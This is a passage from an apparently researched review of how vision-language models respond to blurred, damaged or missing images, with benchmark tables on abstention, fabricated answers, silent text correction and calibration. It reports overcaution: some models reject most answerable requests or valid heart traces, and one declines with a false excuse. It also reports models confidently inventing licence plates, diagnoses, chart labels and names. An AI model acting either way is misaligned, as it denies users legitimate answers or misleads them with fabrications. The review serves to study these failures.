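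| Model | Plain question: declined unanswerable | Plain question: attempted answerable | Yes-or-no: caught unanswerable | Yes-or-no: accepted answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 100% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 100% | 86.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 100% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 100% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 100% | 81.5% | 74.8% |
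| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6% | 100% | 91.4% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 100% | 49.7% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 100% | 60.3% | 74.2% |
| **Open average** | **11.4%** | **100%** | **78.0%** | **77.2%** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 100% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| **Closed average** | **16.3%** | **98.0%** | **94.9%** | **68.4%** |

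When the prompt was a plain question, even the best model answered more than three-quarters of the unanswerable questions. Closed models did somewhat better on average, but three old models (the two LLaVA models and mPLUG-Owl2) pull the open average down. Without them, it is 17.1%. The closed models are all small, cheap versions, so the table is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

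With the yes-or-no question, the open models rejected 67 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and 23 points more of the answerable ones. For the closed models, the increases were 79 and 30 points. If the models had just said no more often regardless of the question, the two increases would have been about equal, so they could evidently tell many of the questions apart. He and Chen found that the models' internal activations also separated the two kinds of question. The yes-or-no scores are probably too high, however, because a model had vetted the unanswerable questions.

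The number of answerable requests stopped by mistake varies greatly between models. Suppose a company asks the yes-or-no question before every request, and 50 of 1,000 requests are unanswerable. At these rates, GPT-5.4 mini would stop 45 of the 50, along with 94 of the 950 answerable requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 would stop 49 of the 50, but also 585 of the answerable requests, too many for the service to be of much use.

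Qwen2.5-VL-3B attempted all 150 answerable questions in the test, but it gave a correct answer, or a correct reason for declining, on only 30% of all 300 questions. It therefore got between 70 and 90 of the 150 right. This means that some of the answerable questions it would reject when asked for a judgement are ones it would have got wrong.

Of the 150 unanswerable test questions, only 21 concern text or symbols, the category most relevant to unreadable text. When asked plainly, Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 10 of these, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 7, GPT-5.4 mini declined 6, and the best open model declined 5. The three closed models declined a larger share of these questions than of the unanswerable counting questions, where every model declined fewer than 13%. But with a sample of 21, Gemini's true rate of declining such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%.

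When asked to judge whether the same 21 items were answerable, seven of the eleven models answered no every time. For some of them, this mostly reflected a general tendency to answer no. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes to only 6 of the 21 answerable text questions, while GPT-5.4 mini answered yes to 18.

A refusal can also rest on a wrong observation. One question was about the number on a blue billboard that was too far away and out of focus to read. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a number when asked plainly. When told to first judge whether the question could be answered, the model responded that the question was unanswerable because the image showed no billboard. An abstention score counts that response as a success, although a user who trusted the explanation would wrongly believe there was no billboard.

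### Permission to say "unknown"

A milder intervention is to ask the question as usual and add a line allowing the model to decline. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that the added line nearly solved some tests on natural images but failed on images of galaxies.

*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a test in which six models from 2024 and early 2025 sorted 1,000 photographs into everyday categories such as cat, ship and truck. The researchers damaged the photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur, pixelation or mixed-in patterns. When the models were not given the option to answer "unknown", their accuracy fell as the damage grew. When they had that option, they used it more often on worse images, and their accuracy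 on the images they did classify stayed much higher, close to perfect in several settings. That measure does not show how many of the rejected images a model would have classified correctly.

A second test mixed 1,800 photographs that belonged to the categories with 1,200 that did not. GPT-4o mini labelled 97% of the 1,200 "unknown", and 96% of its "unknown" labels were right. The form of the reply made more difference to two older models. Qwen2 7B labelled 22% of the 1,200 "unknown" when it had to answer at once, 76% when it reasoned first, and 92% when it described the image first. GPT-4o mini's rate was about 97% in all three cases.

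The models had to sort 5,000 telescope images of galaxies into four shapes. Volunteers had already classified these images, and their disagreement was used to measure how ambiguous each image was. The models were less accurate on images that the volunteers disagreed about more. Allowing the models to answer "unknown" barely improved their accuracy, because they did not use that answer where they were likely to be wrong.

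The difference probably arises because recognizing an ambiguous image takes more knowledge of its subject than recognizing a damaged one. Heavy noise over a photograph of a cat is obvious without knowing anything about cats. A galaxy image can look clean but leave it unclear whether faint spiral arms are present, and noticing this takes some knowledge of what faint arms look like. The captions support this explanation. When Wang and Nalisnick asked for 20 descriptions of each damaged photograph, the descriptions varied more as the damage increased, and most for the images the model went on to reject. The descriptions of galaxies were equally uniform whether or not the volunteers agreed.

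A model that lacks expertise can also be too cautious. The researchers gave the models 1,000 heart traces, half normal and half abnormal, mixed with 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o mini rejected all the drawings, but only 36% of its rejections were drawings, which implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real traces. The prompt allowed models to answer "unknown" for traces they could not classify, so some of those rejections may have correctly reflected the model's limits, but they would still make it useless for classifying heart traces.

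In the Uruguayan archive, most models filled the empty region even though they had permission to write "[ilegible]". On this account, permission should have helped, because printed text is familiar to these models. But the damage covered only a small part of an otherwise readable page, and the models had to keep following the instruction through a long transcription. A model that rejects a picture covered in noise may still fail to mark one illegible line.

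### With no image at all

In the most extreme case, the model receives no image at all. *MIRAGE* introduces Phantom-0 to measure how models respond to this. It contains 200 questions that refer to an image but come without one, with ten in each of 20 categories, including medical scans, handwriting and licence plates. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of replies that did neither.

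The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All had high rates, averaging over 60% across the categories, and some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors. Most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100% when they were given a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The instruction is meant to keep a model faithful to the image, but it also implies that an image is present.

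Some of the invented details were text. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342". Both it and Gemini 2.5 Pro were asked to transcribe a handwritten note, and the request gave no hint of what the note said. Gemini 3 Pro produced a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an apology for not being strong enough.

Invented diagnoses tended to be diseases rather than "normal". The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. "Normal" and refusals were among the most common outcomes, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. The prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment, so these results show what can happen when an upload fails but the software tells the model that it succeeded. Models usually admitted more often that an image was missing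 when they ran in the companies' own chat apps, but adding a similar false statement removed that advantage.

Models can also score well on image tests without images. *MIRAGE* gives the number of questions three models answered correctly without the images, and their accuracy with the images. The rates for random guessing assume five options per question in the first two tests and four in the third.

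| Test | Random choice | GPT-5.1, without → with image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without → with | Gemini 3 Pro, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 44% → 62% | 45% → 64% | 32% → 69% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 44% → 66% | 49% → 66% | 38% → 78% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25% | 48% → 76% | 50% → 68% | 45% → 81% |

*MIRAGE* reports that, across four models and six tests, accuracy without the images averaged 70% to 80% of accuracy with them. That ratio exaggerates how much the models got from the question, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test where a model scores 70% with images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy. The paper also states that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. Without images, the model scored 32%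 on MicroVQA and 38% on MedXpertQA-MM, and adding them raised its scores by 37 and 40 points.

Researchers removed the images from 100,000 training questions in ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test on chest X-rays, and trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on what remained. On held-out questions, the model beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the test's questions and options were written, which radiologists had no reason to study. Its score shows that the wording gives away many of the answers, and doesn't measure whether a computer can diagnose an X-ray without seeing it.

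The researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. Its accuracy was lower on all three tests in the table than when they omitted the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. *MIRAGE* takes this as a sign that the model works in two ways, and that it draws on more hidden patterns when it behaves as if it had an image. That is possible, but the comparison used one model and one wording, and the extra sentence also changed the form of the answer.

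This is a reason for testers to leave out the image without saying so. If the prompt says the image is missing, they may underestimate how many questions the model can answer from text, and they can't find out whether the model would have pointed out the missing image by itself.

### When the image is there but does little

The no-image results suggest that models may sometimes ignore an image they do have. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for this by asking each question with and without its image. They called a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in very similar wording both times, and grounded if the model, without the image, said that it could not answer or was unsure.

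They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, one wording produced a mirage-like pair of replies and another produced a grounded pair. A tester who tries only one wording can therefore misjudge how a model handles a question.

The researchers then trained probes on activations from two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, to predict which kind of reply the model had given with the image present. In the closely matched pairs, simple probes on the main stream of activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 45% to 67% for a classifier that saw only the words of the replies. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% in one case. That result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had defined the labels by how much the replies changed when they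 removed the image, and the probes used activations from when the model was processing the reply.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two causes of mirages. The model may answer from the text alone, or it may build an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a radiology test whose questions contain few clues to the answer, and less well on tests where the text often suggests the answer. They present this as a hypothesis, since their evidence is correlational and they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. If the second cause is real, removing clues from the questions would not stop the mirages it produces.

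A model that gives the same answer with and without a clear image may still have used the image. If it guesses from the question that a stop sign is red, and a clear photograph then shows a red sign, it should answer "red" both times.

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) degraded the image gradually. Their main test, POPE, asks whether a named object is in a picture, and in the usual version half the correct answers are "yes". Seven open models scored 94% to 98% with the full image, 76% to 81% when random black patches covered three-quarters of it, and 50% to 57% with no image.

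Some of that resilience is reasonable. A quarter of a street scene may be enough to show that it contains a car, and an object absent from the original picture is still absent after the picture is covered. In a more telling test, the researchers blacked out only the pixels of the object in question, and the models still answered 67% to 94% of the time that it was present. The silhouette remained, which could justify some of those answers. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered 27% to 63% of the time that the original was there.

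Lan and colleagues also added an "unknown" option to the questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose it.

| Model | Clean image | 75% blacked out | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo 7B | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
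| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma chose "unknown" for most noisy images, as Wang and Nalisnick's results would suggest, but rarely when black patches hid most of the picture and never when the image was missing. Noise had hurt these two models the most. Without the "unknown" option, their accuracy on noisy images was 60% and 54%, while several of the other models still scored above 70% and so had more reason to answer.

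### What a no-image control can show

The "unknown" rates show that tests with missing images are a poor substitute for tests with blurred ones. A tester who saw only the last column would conclude that Qwen3-VL-32B never admits ignorance, while one who saw only the noise column would think it cautious. Conversely, a model trained to point out missing attachments might still invent the digits in a smudged total.

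Running a test without images shows how often a model can answer correctly from the question alone. If a model gets 30% of a test's blurred prices right with the images and 28% without them, the 30% is no evidence that it read the prices. A high score without images means that the questions give away the answers or that the answers are easy to guess, and the tester should fix that before using the test to measure reading.

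The comparison cannot show which part of the image made a difference. A blurred receipt still has a shop's name, a list of items and perhaps a legible subtotal, all of which disappear along with the blurred total when the tester removes the image. A second control keeps the page and erases only the unreadable region. Suppose a model gives the right total on this many of 100 receipts (the numbers are invented):

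| What the model receives | Correct totals |
|---|---|
| Question only | 4 |
| Receipt with the total erased | 31 |
| Receipt with the total blurred | 35 |
| Sharp receipt | 96 |

The model gave 31 more correct answers with the blurred receipt than with no image. With the blurred characters erased, it still gave 27 more, perhaps by adding up the items on the rest of the receipt. The blurred characters themselves therefore contributed about four correct answers, which could easily be chance with only 100 receipts.

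If the model writes 14.99 whether the total is erased or blurred, the blur probably did not determine the answer, but the model may still have inferred 14.99 correctly from the items above. If the answers differ, the blur had some influence, but the model may not have been able to read the blurred total.

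## Results from blurred charts and damaged documents

An otherwise clear page with one unreadable label or line is more common than a missing image, and the model has to notice that it can't read that part. SciFigBench, the chart test from Oamen and colleagues, imitates this case with 228 blurred labels that can't be inferred from the rest of the chart and 215 that can.

### One blurred label

Eight models answered a direct question about each blurred label, such as which name comes second in the legend. GPT-4o then judged the replies.

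In one chart, the blur hides the label "Academic Funding". GPT-5.2 had described the intact chart correctly. When asked about the blurred copy, it answered "Customer Support", a category that is not in the figure, and expressed no doubt.

The table sets these results beside each model's score for describing clear charts, where 100 means no errors.

| Model | Describing clear charts | Admitted a problem with an unrecoverable label | Specific answers that were right, recoverable labels |
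|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 14% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 15% |

The two models that describe charts best score almost the same on that skill, but their rates of admitting they cannot see a detail differ by 63 percentage points. Gemini's admission rate is 71% in the paper's results table and text, though one figure caption gives it as 90%. With 228 labels, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 77%, which is still far above every other model's.

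GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer for 96% of the unrecoverable labels and admitted a problem for 8%. These rates add up to more than 100% because a reply can admit a problem and still guess. Of 228 replies, about 219 gave an answer and 18 admitted a problem, so at least 9, or half of the admissions, must have done both. A person reading such a reply would still see the warning, but software that extracts only the label would lose it.

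The main results don't include a fabrication rate for Gemini, so some of its 71% may also be hedged guesses. They don't show how often it hesitated over recoverable or intact labels either, so part of the 71% could be general caution. However, Gemini answered 81% of ordinary reasoning questions about the charts correctly, the highest of the eight models, and it could not have done so if it had declined often.

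All the verdicts come from GPT-4o. People checked its scoring of chart descriptions, where it missed most of the invented content, but the paper reports no such check for blurred labels. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points, but they could easily explain the differences between 5%, 7% and 8%. If GPT-4o wrongly counts even a few replies in a hundred as admissions, some of those models may have made almost none.

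### Asking and describing

Oamen and colleagues also asked the models to describe the whole chart, without pointing them to the blurred part. GPT-5.2 mentioned a problem in 23% of its descriptions, nearly three times its rate when asked directly. The researchers suggest that a direct question pushes a model to give a definite answer, possibly because models are trained to be helpful.

That fits GPT-5.2 but not most of the others. The rate was lower in descriptions for Gemini (59%), all three Qwen models, Gemma and Phi-4. Qwen3-VL-30B's rate, for example, fell from 7% to zero. A description can leave out the blurred label, which counts as neither an admission nor a fabrication, so a low rate may partly reflect omission.

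The prompt may matter more than the form of the task. In another part of SciFigBench, the models answered questions about information that was not in the chart, such as the statistical significance of a difference. A clear refusal scored 1, a hedge 0.5 and an invented answer 0. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.92 and Gemma 0.93, though each had reported a problem with only 8% of blurred labels. However, the prompt for these questions included an instruction to say so if a question concerned something not in the figure, which the blur prompt lacked. The better results could be due to that instruction or to models recognising absent information more easily than blurred information, and this comparison can't separate the two.

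### When the chart gives the label away

Guessing is reasonable when the rest of the image determines the answer. If a bar's printed value is blurred but its top lines up with 40 on the axis, a model should infer that the value is 40.

When the models gave specific answers about recoverable labels, 14% to 66% were right, depending on the model. For unrecoverable labels, 5% to 14% were right. The stronger models evidently used the rest of the chart when it helped, but GPT-5.2 kept answering when it didn't. It gave about 219 specific answers about unrecoverable labels, and even if 14% of them were right, nearly 190 would be wrong.

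The models' inferences were more accurate in free descriptions. GPT-5.2 was right in 77% of the cases where it stated a recoverable label, Gemini in 73%, and Llama 4 in 58%, up from 34% under direct questioning. But these percentages count only the labels each model stated, and a model writing a description can omit labels that are hard to infer, which may partly explain the higher figures.

### Correcting text that is perfectly legible

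The language prior can also make models misread sharp text. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited a photograph of a sign so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL". Models still read the sign as "MOTEL". They also read a door sign changed from "PULL" to "PULLa" as "PULL".

The researchers examined two open models to look for a cause. At each layer of the language model, they compared the probability of the first wrong token with that of the correct one. Layers that attended more to the part of the image containing the text favoured the wrong token less. Blending the best of those layers into the final one raised scores by about 4% on the researchers' own test of 1,730 items, which focuses on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare terms. The gain suggests that weak attention to the text is part of the cause, but it is small enough that there may be other causes.

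Lee and colleagues at Amazon measured the habit on whole documents. In the first version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, they altered some of the longer words in 1,706 documents and rendered the results as clean pages for seven models to transcribe. For instance, "standard" became "sdanartd" when they scrambled its inner letters, "stsnbard" when they substituted lookalikes, and "xkpmewqi" when they used random letters. The correct transcription was always the altered word.

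The table covers the 891 documents from scientific papers. The middle columns show how many points each model lost on F1, a word-level score that combines precision and recall. The last column shows the share of each model's errors on scrambled words in which it wrote the original spelling.

| Model | Random letters | Scrambled | Lookalikes | Errors on scrambled words that restored the original |
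|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.9 | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.9 | 6.5 | 12.4 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 45% |
| MinerU 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 18% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 33% |
| GLM-OCR | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 25% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0% |

Scrambled words are the best evidence that the models correct text, because no ordinary misreading turns "sdanartd" back into "standard". By contrast, a program can undo a lookalike substitution by accident if it confuses the same two letters again, and about 15% of Tesseract's errors on lookalikes restored the original. With random letters, there was no similar familiar word to restore, and the models almost never produced the original. They still made mistakes, so they may misread an account number or product code even though they are unlikely to correct it.

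Qwen3-VL-4B lost the most accuracy on all three kinds of alteration. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B had the second-largest loss on lookalikes but lost less than DeepSeek-OCR 2 on scrambled words and random letters. GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL, which were built to read documents, lost little. They made few errors on scrambled words, but a quarter to a third of those errors were restorations of the original word.

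The July 2026 version of the paper extends the test to 15 systems and to English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters on each page altered. Lee and colleagues find the least damage in traditional programs, more in specialised document models and most in general-purpose ones, and they attribute this order to the strength of the language prior. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, complicates that explanation. Altering the English pages raised its word error rate by at most 0.23 percentage points, about as little as for the traditional programs, and none of its errors on scrambled words restored the original word.

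The specialised model olmOCR-2 was at the other extreme, with restorations making up 59% of its errors on scrambled words. Such figures are shares of the misread words, not of all altered words as the paper's text says. olmOCR-2 misread about 5% of scrambled words, so it silently corrected about 3% of all scrambled words.

The alterations also caused errors in the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.4% of words wrong on the original English pages, but 2.9% of the untouched words wrong on the pages with scrambled words. If real damage has the same effect, someone checking a transcription should look at the text near a damaged patch as well as the patch itself.

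A closer test on Qwen3-VL-4B suggests that the model can correct a scrambled word even after detecting something odd about it. Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each page and asked the model to read it. At several layers, the model paid more attention to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled normally. It restored 20 of 409 scrambled words, and 19 of those were among the quarter whose internal representations changed least when scrambled. It restored short words most often, correcting 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters and none of the 138 with eight or more.

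Telling a model not to correct anything only partly helped. When the prompt also warned that the page might contain typos and scrambled words, two Qwen models made about 30% to 50% fewer of the extra errors caused by the alterations. The warning slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered pages, where Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate rose from 0.29% to 0.66%.

### What the character error rate hides

Researchers usually score a transcription by its character error rate. They line the output up with the correct text and count the edits needed to turn one into the other:

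character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct text

The word error rate does the same with whole words. Both count every edit equally, whatever it does to the meaning. Suppose a page has 2,000 characters (the errors below are invented):

| Error | Edits | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A total of 14.90 becomes 74.90 | 1 | 0.05% |
| "Juan" becomes "José" | 3 | 0.15% |
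| An invented "María Gómez" appears on a new line | 12 | 0.6% |
| 40 commas are missing | 40 | 2% |

By this measure, the missing commas are 40 times as bad as the wrong total. The rate can also penalise a model more for marking text as illegible than for inventing it. If the correct text leaves an unreadable region blank, a model that writes "[ilegible]" there makes ten insertions, while one that invents a six-letter word makes only six.

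In real documents from the Uruguayan archive, Gardella and colleagues found four kinds of failure, only some of which show up clearly in the character error rate. Models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or repeated text endlessly, often after a long row of dots. These failures add hundreds of edits and help explain why some models have a low median error but a high mean. DocTR, the traditional program, beat only 2 of the 14 vision-language configurations on median character error but 9 on the mean. Someone choosing a system for that archive could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which measure they used.

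The other failures amounted to few edits. Besides swapping names and countries, models corrected misspellings and added words that were not on the page. In lists of names, they sometimes added people who were not listed, even where the text was clear. In such an archive, an extra name could wrongly connect someone to an event, even though it amounts to perhaps a dozen character edits.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but do not count them, so the study doesn't show how often invented names occur. They recommend marking the names, dates and identifiers in the reference text and scoring them separately. On a page with 20 names, changing one "Juan" to "José" would then count as a 5% error in names, compared with a 0.15% error in characters.

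### How accuracy falls as damage increases

Other tests have measured how much image damage a model can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters started with 720 university entrance exam questions, each rendered as a page image. They made 21 damaged copies of each, with seven levels of blur, seven of noise combined with darkness, and seven of tilted perspective. Including the originals, there were 15,840 images. The three models tested date from 2024, so the results are mainly useful for showing how performance declines as damage increases.

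All three models tolerated mild damage. Their errors rose steeply near the highest levels of damage, with some sudden jumps before that, so a small loss of image quality could have a large effect or almost none, depending on how damaged the image already was. Noise and darkness did less harm than blur or perspective distortion.

At the strongest blur, where people could hardly read the pages, the weakest model, LLaVA-OneVision, had an average word error rate above 100%. Returning no text would score exactly 100%, because every word would count as a deletion. LLaVA-OneVision did worse than that because it added words that were not on the page, whether invented or repeated.

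At the same blur level, Gemini 1.5 Pro still answered about as many exam questions correctly as the two open models did from sharp pages. It may have recovered letters that people could not. The questions came from published exams, so it may also have recognised some of them from its training data, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, ran a similar test, OCR-Robust, on 18 more recent systems. Its 812 images fall into two groups, one of documents, receipts, signs and other mostly textual images, the other of charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They applied five kinds of damage at three levels each: two types of blur, a rubbery distortion, misaligned colours and a layer of snow. They report the accuracy that each system kept under its worst combination of damage and severity, as a share of its accuracy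 on clean images. Multiplying that share by the clean accuracy gives these results:

| System | Text, clean | Text, worst damage | Charts and tables, clean | Charts and tables, worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 80% | 70% | 78% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 60% | 72% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 60% | 57% | 37% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 63% | 50% | 62% | 40% |
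| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 53% | 40% | 26% | 21% |

Under the worst damage, systems kept on average 83% of their accuracy on textual images, but 68% on charts, tables and diagrams. Misaligned colours caused much of the loss in the second group, probably because those images rely on fine visual detail. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was the best model on clean charts but fell below both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 under the worst damage, so a ranking on clean images can be a poor guide to which model to use on damaged ones.

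Passing the image through a text reader first did not help (last row). The second model receives only the reader's output, and a chart loses much of its meaning when reduced to text.

Real images often have several faults at once, and these can compound. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Several other pairs lowered it by less than the sum, so adding the separate effects does not reliably predict the combined one.

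Neither test measures how often a model says that it can't read an image. A model that answers correctly on 40 of 100 damaged images gets the same accuracy whether it guesses wrongly on the other 60 or says that it can't read them.

The design of OCR-Robust would discourage models from admitting that they can't read an image. The prompt ends with an instruction to output only the answer, with no explanation, and "I can't read this" counts as wrong. Cheng and colleagues also left out pixelation, the most damaging of 18 candidate effects, because it made characters unrecognisable and the task effectively unsolvable. That is sensible for measuring how well models read, but it removes many of the images for which a model should decline to answer.

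In both of these tests and in SciFigBench, noise harmed reading less than blur or geometric distortion did. Yet in earlier tests, some models answered "unknown" when images were very noisy but kept answering when black patches hid most of the picture. The fact that a model declines to read noisy images is therefore poor evidence that it will decline to read blurred ones.

### The dispute over filling in

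Filling in from context is often useful. On the median page of the Uruguayan archive, the best vision-language model got about a fifth as many words wrong as DocTR did, and Gardella and colleagues attribute part of such models' strength to their use of context on degraded text. Gemini also made correct inferences about blurred chart labels. For many purposes, the user wants the restored word. Someone searching an archive for "abejas" (bees) benefits if the transcription has silently corrected the typist's "avejas".

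Some readers need a transcription to preserve the document's errors. A historian may want the typist's spelling because it helps to identify who wrote a document. A lawyer needs the contract as signed, even if it names the wrong party. If a birth certificate says "Gonzales" and the transcription says "González", the correction may follow standard Spanish spelling but lead someone to search for the wrong family.

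Context also helps least with the details where errors matter most. It is often enough to restore a missing "the", but seldom enough to restore a surname, a date or an amount. A model that fills in a plausible surname will usually get it wrong, and the result will look as trustworthy as the correctly restored words around it.

The models also correct spelling too inconsistently for a reader to allow for it. One Qwen model in the Uruguayan study changed "avejas" to the standard spelling but left "permamentes" as it was, so its transcription was neither a faithful copy nor a properly corrected text. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, asked several models, including GPT-4o and a Claude model, to find and fix real spelling errors in images. Even when correction was the task, the models fell well short of people, particularly at fixing the errors.

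Much of this disagreement disappears once the user says what the output is for. Lee and colleagues accept that correcting a genuine error can be useful, but object to it when the task calls for literal text. Whether a model can stop correcting without reading less accurately is a harder question, but it evidently can on legible text. Gemini 3 Flash had a word error rate of 0.34% on clean English pages while rewriting almost nothing.

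On damaged text the trade-off is probably real, because a model that ignored context would lose the correct restorations along with the false ones. A model would do better to keep the inference but mark it, for instance by writing "Gonz[ale]s" when the middle letters are a guess. A search index could ignore the brackets, and a historian could check the guessed letters. None of these transcription studies scored models on whether they marked their guesses, and the Uruguayan results suggest that asking for such marks in the prompt would often not be enough.

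### Whether stronger models admit more

Among the eight models in SciFigBench, those that described charts better also tended to admit more uncertainty. Oamen and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is about 0.7 when only the direct questions are counted, and with only eight models, a value that high could arise by chance. GPT-5.2, one of the two strongest models, was the exception. It ranked first for description but admitted no more uncertainty than Gemma 3, which was far worse at reading charts.

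Within one model family, the relationship between size and flagging problems is similarly weak. The 8B and 30B versions of Qwen3-VL each flagged a problem with 7% of unrecoverable labels. The 235B version flagged 15%, which still left about six in seven without a warning.

Larger models do not reliably rewrite less. In the Amazon tests, Qwen3.5's errors on clean English fell from 0.39% of words at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.14% at 9 billion, but the number of extra errors caused by altered text did not fall with them. That number was lowest at 2 billion parameters, and it was higher and roughly constant from 4 billion to 27 billion. In the first version of the study, Qwen3-VL-235B lost fewer points than the 4B model, but when it misread a scrambled word, it was more likely to have restored the original, so a model's remaining errors may become harder to spot as it improves.

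A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its general ability. Gemini models did best in SciFigBench, in the later Amazon test on English and in OCR-Robust, possibly because their training favours close attention to the image. However, they do not reliably indicate when they lack information. Gemini 3 Pro invented a licence plate and a handwritten note when no image was attached.

Stronger models can read some text that weaker ones can't, so they have fewer regions where they might invent details. But some regions are unreadable to any model, and the evidence gives no reason to assume that a better reader will say when it can't read them. The SciFigBench experiments ran from March to May 2026, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Anyone relying on one of those models would need to test how often it admits it can't read something, because that can't be inferred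 from a high reading score.

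## Confidence, token probabilities and internal signals as warnings

A model that reads a smudged number as "14.99" may still show signs of uncertainty outside its answer. It might report low confidence when asked, spread its probability over several possible digits, or carry some trace of the problem in its internal activations. Software could use any of these signals to hold back the answer until a person has checked the image.

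Researchers often score such a signal by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Ties count as half, so a signal that gives every answer the same value scores 0.5.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is the certainty that a model puts in words or numbers when asked. Anyone can get it from a commercial chat app. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested it on GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three commercial models that are now old. They used 36 ordinary questions about photographs and 29 deliberately difficult ones, and asked for a confidence between 0 and 100% with each answer. Another 13 questions involved counting. They damaged every image with noise, blur or JPEG compression in five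 steps and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

Accuracy fell as the damage to the images grew, but confidence fell much less. Claude named the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence when the photograph was sharp. As the blur increased, it answered Kyoto at 80%, 75% and 70%, then Lake Como in Italy at 75%, and finally "Lake" at 60%. Any confidence cut-off that rejected Lake Como would also have rejected a correct answer.

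To measure the mismatch, Borszukovszki and colleagues sorted the answers into bins by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

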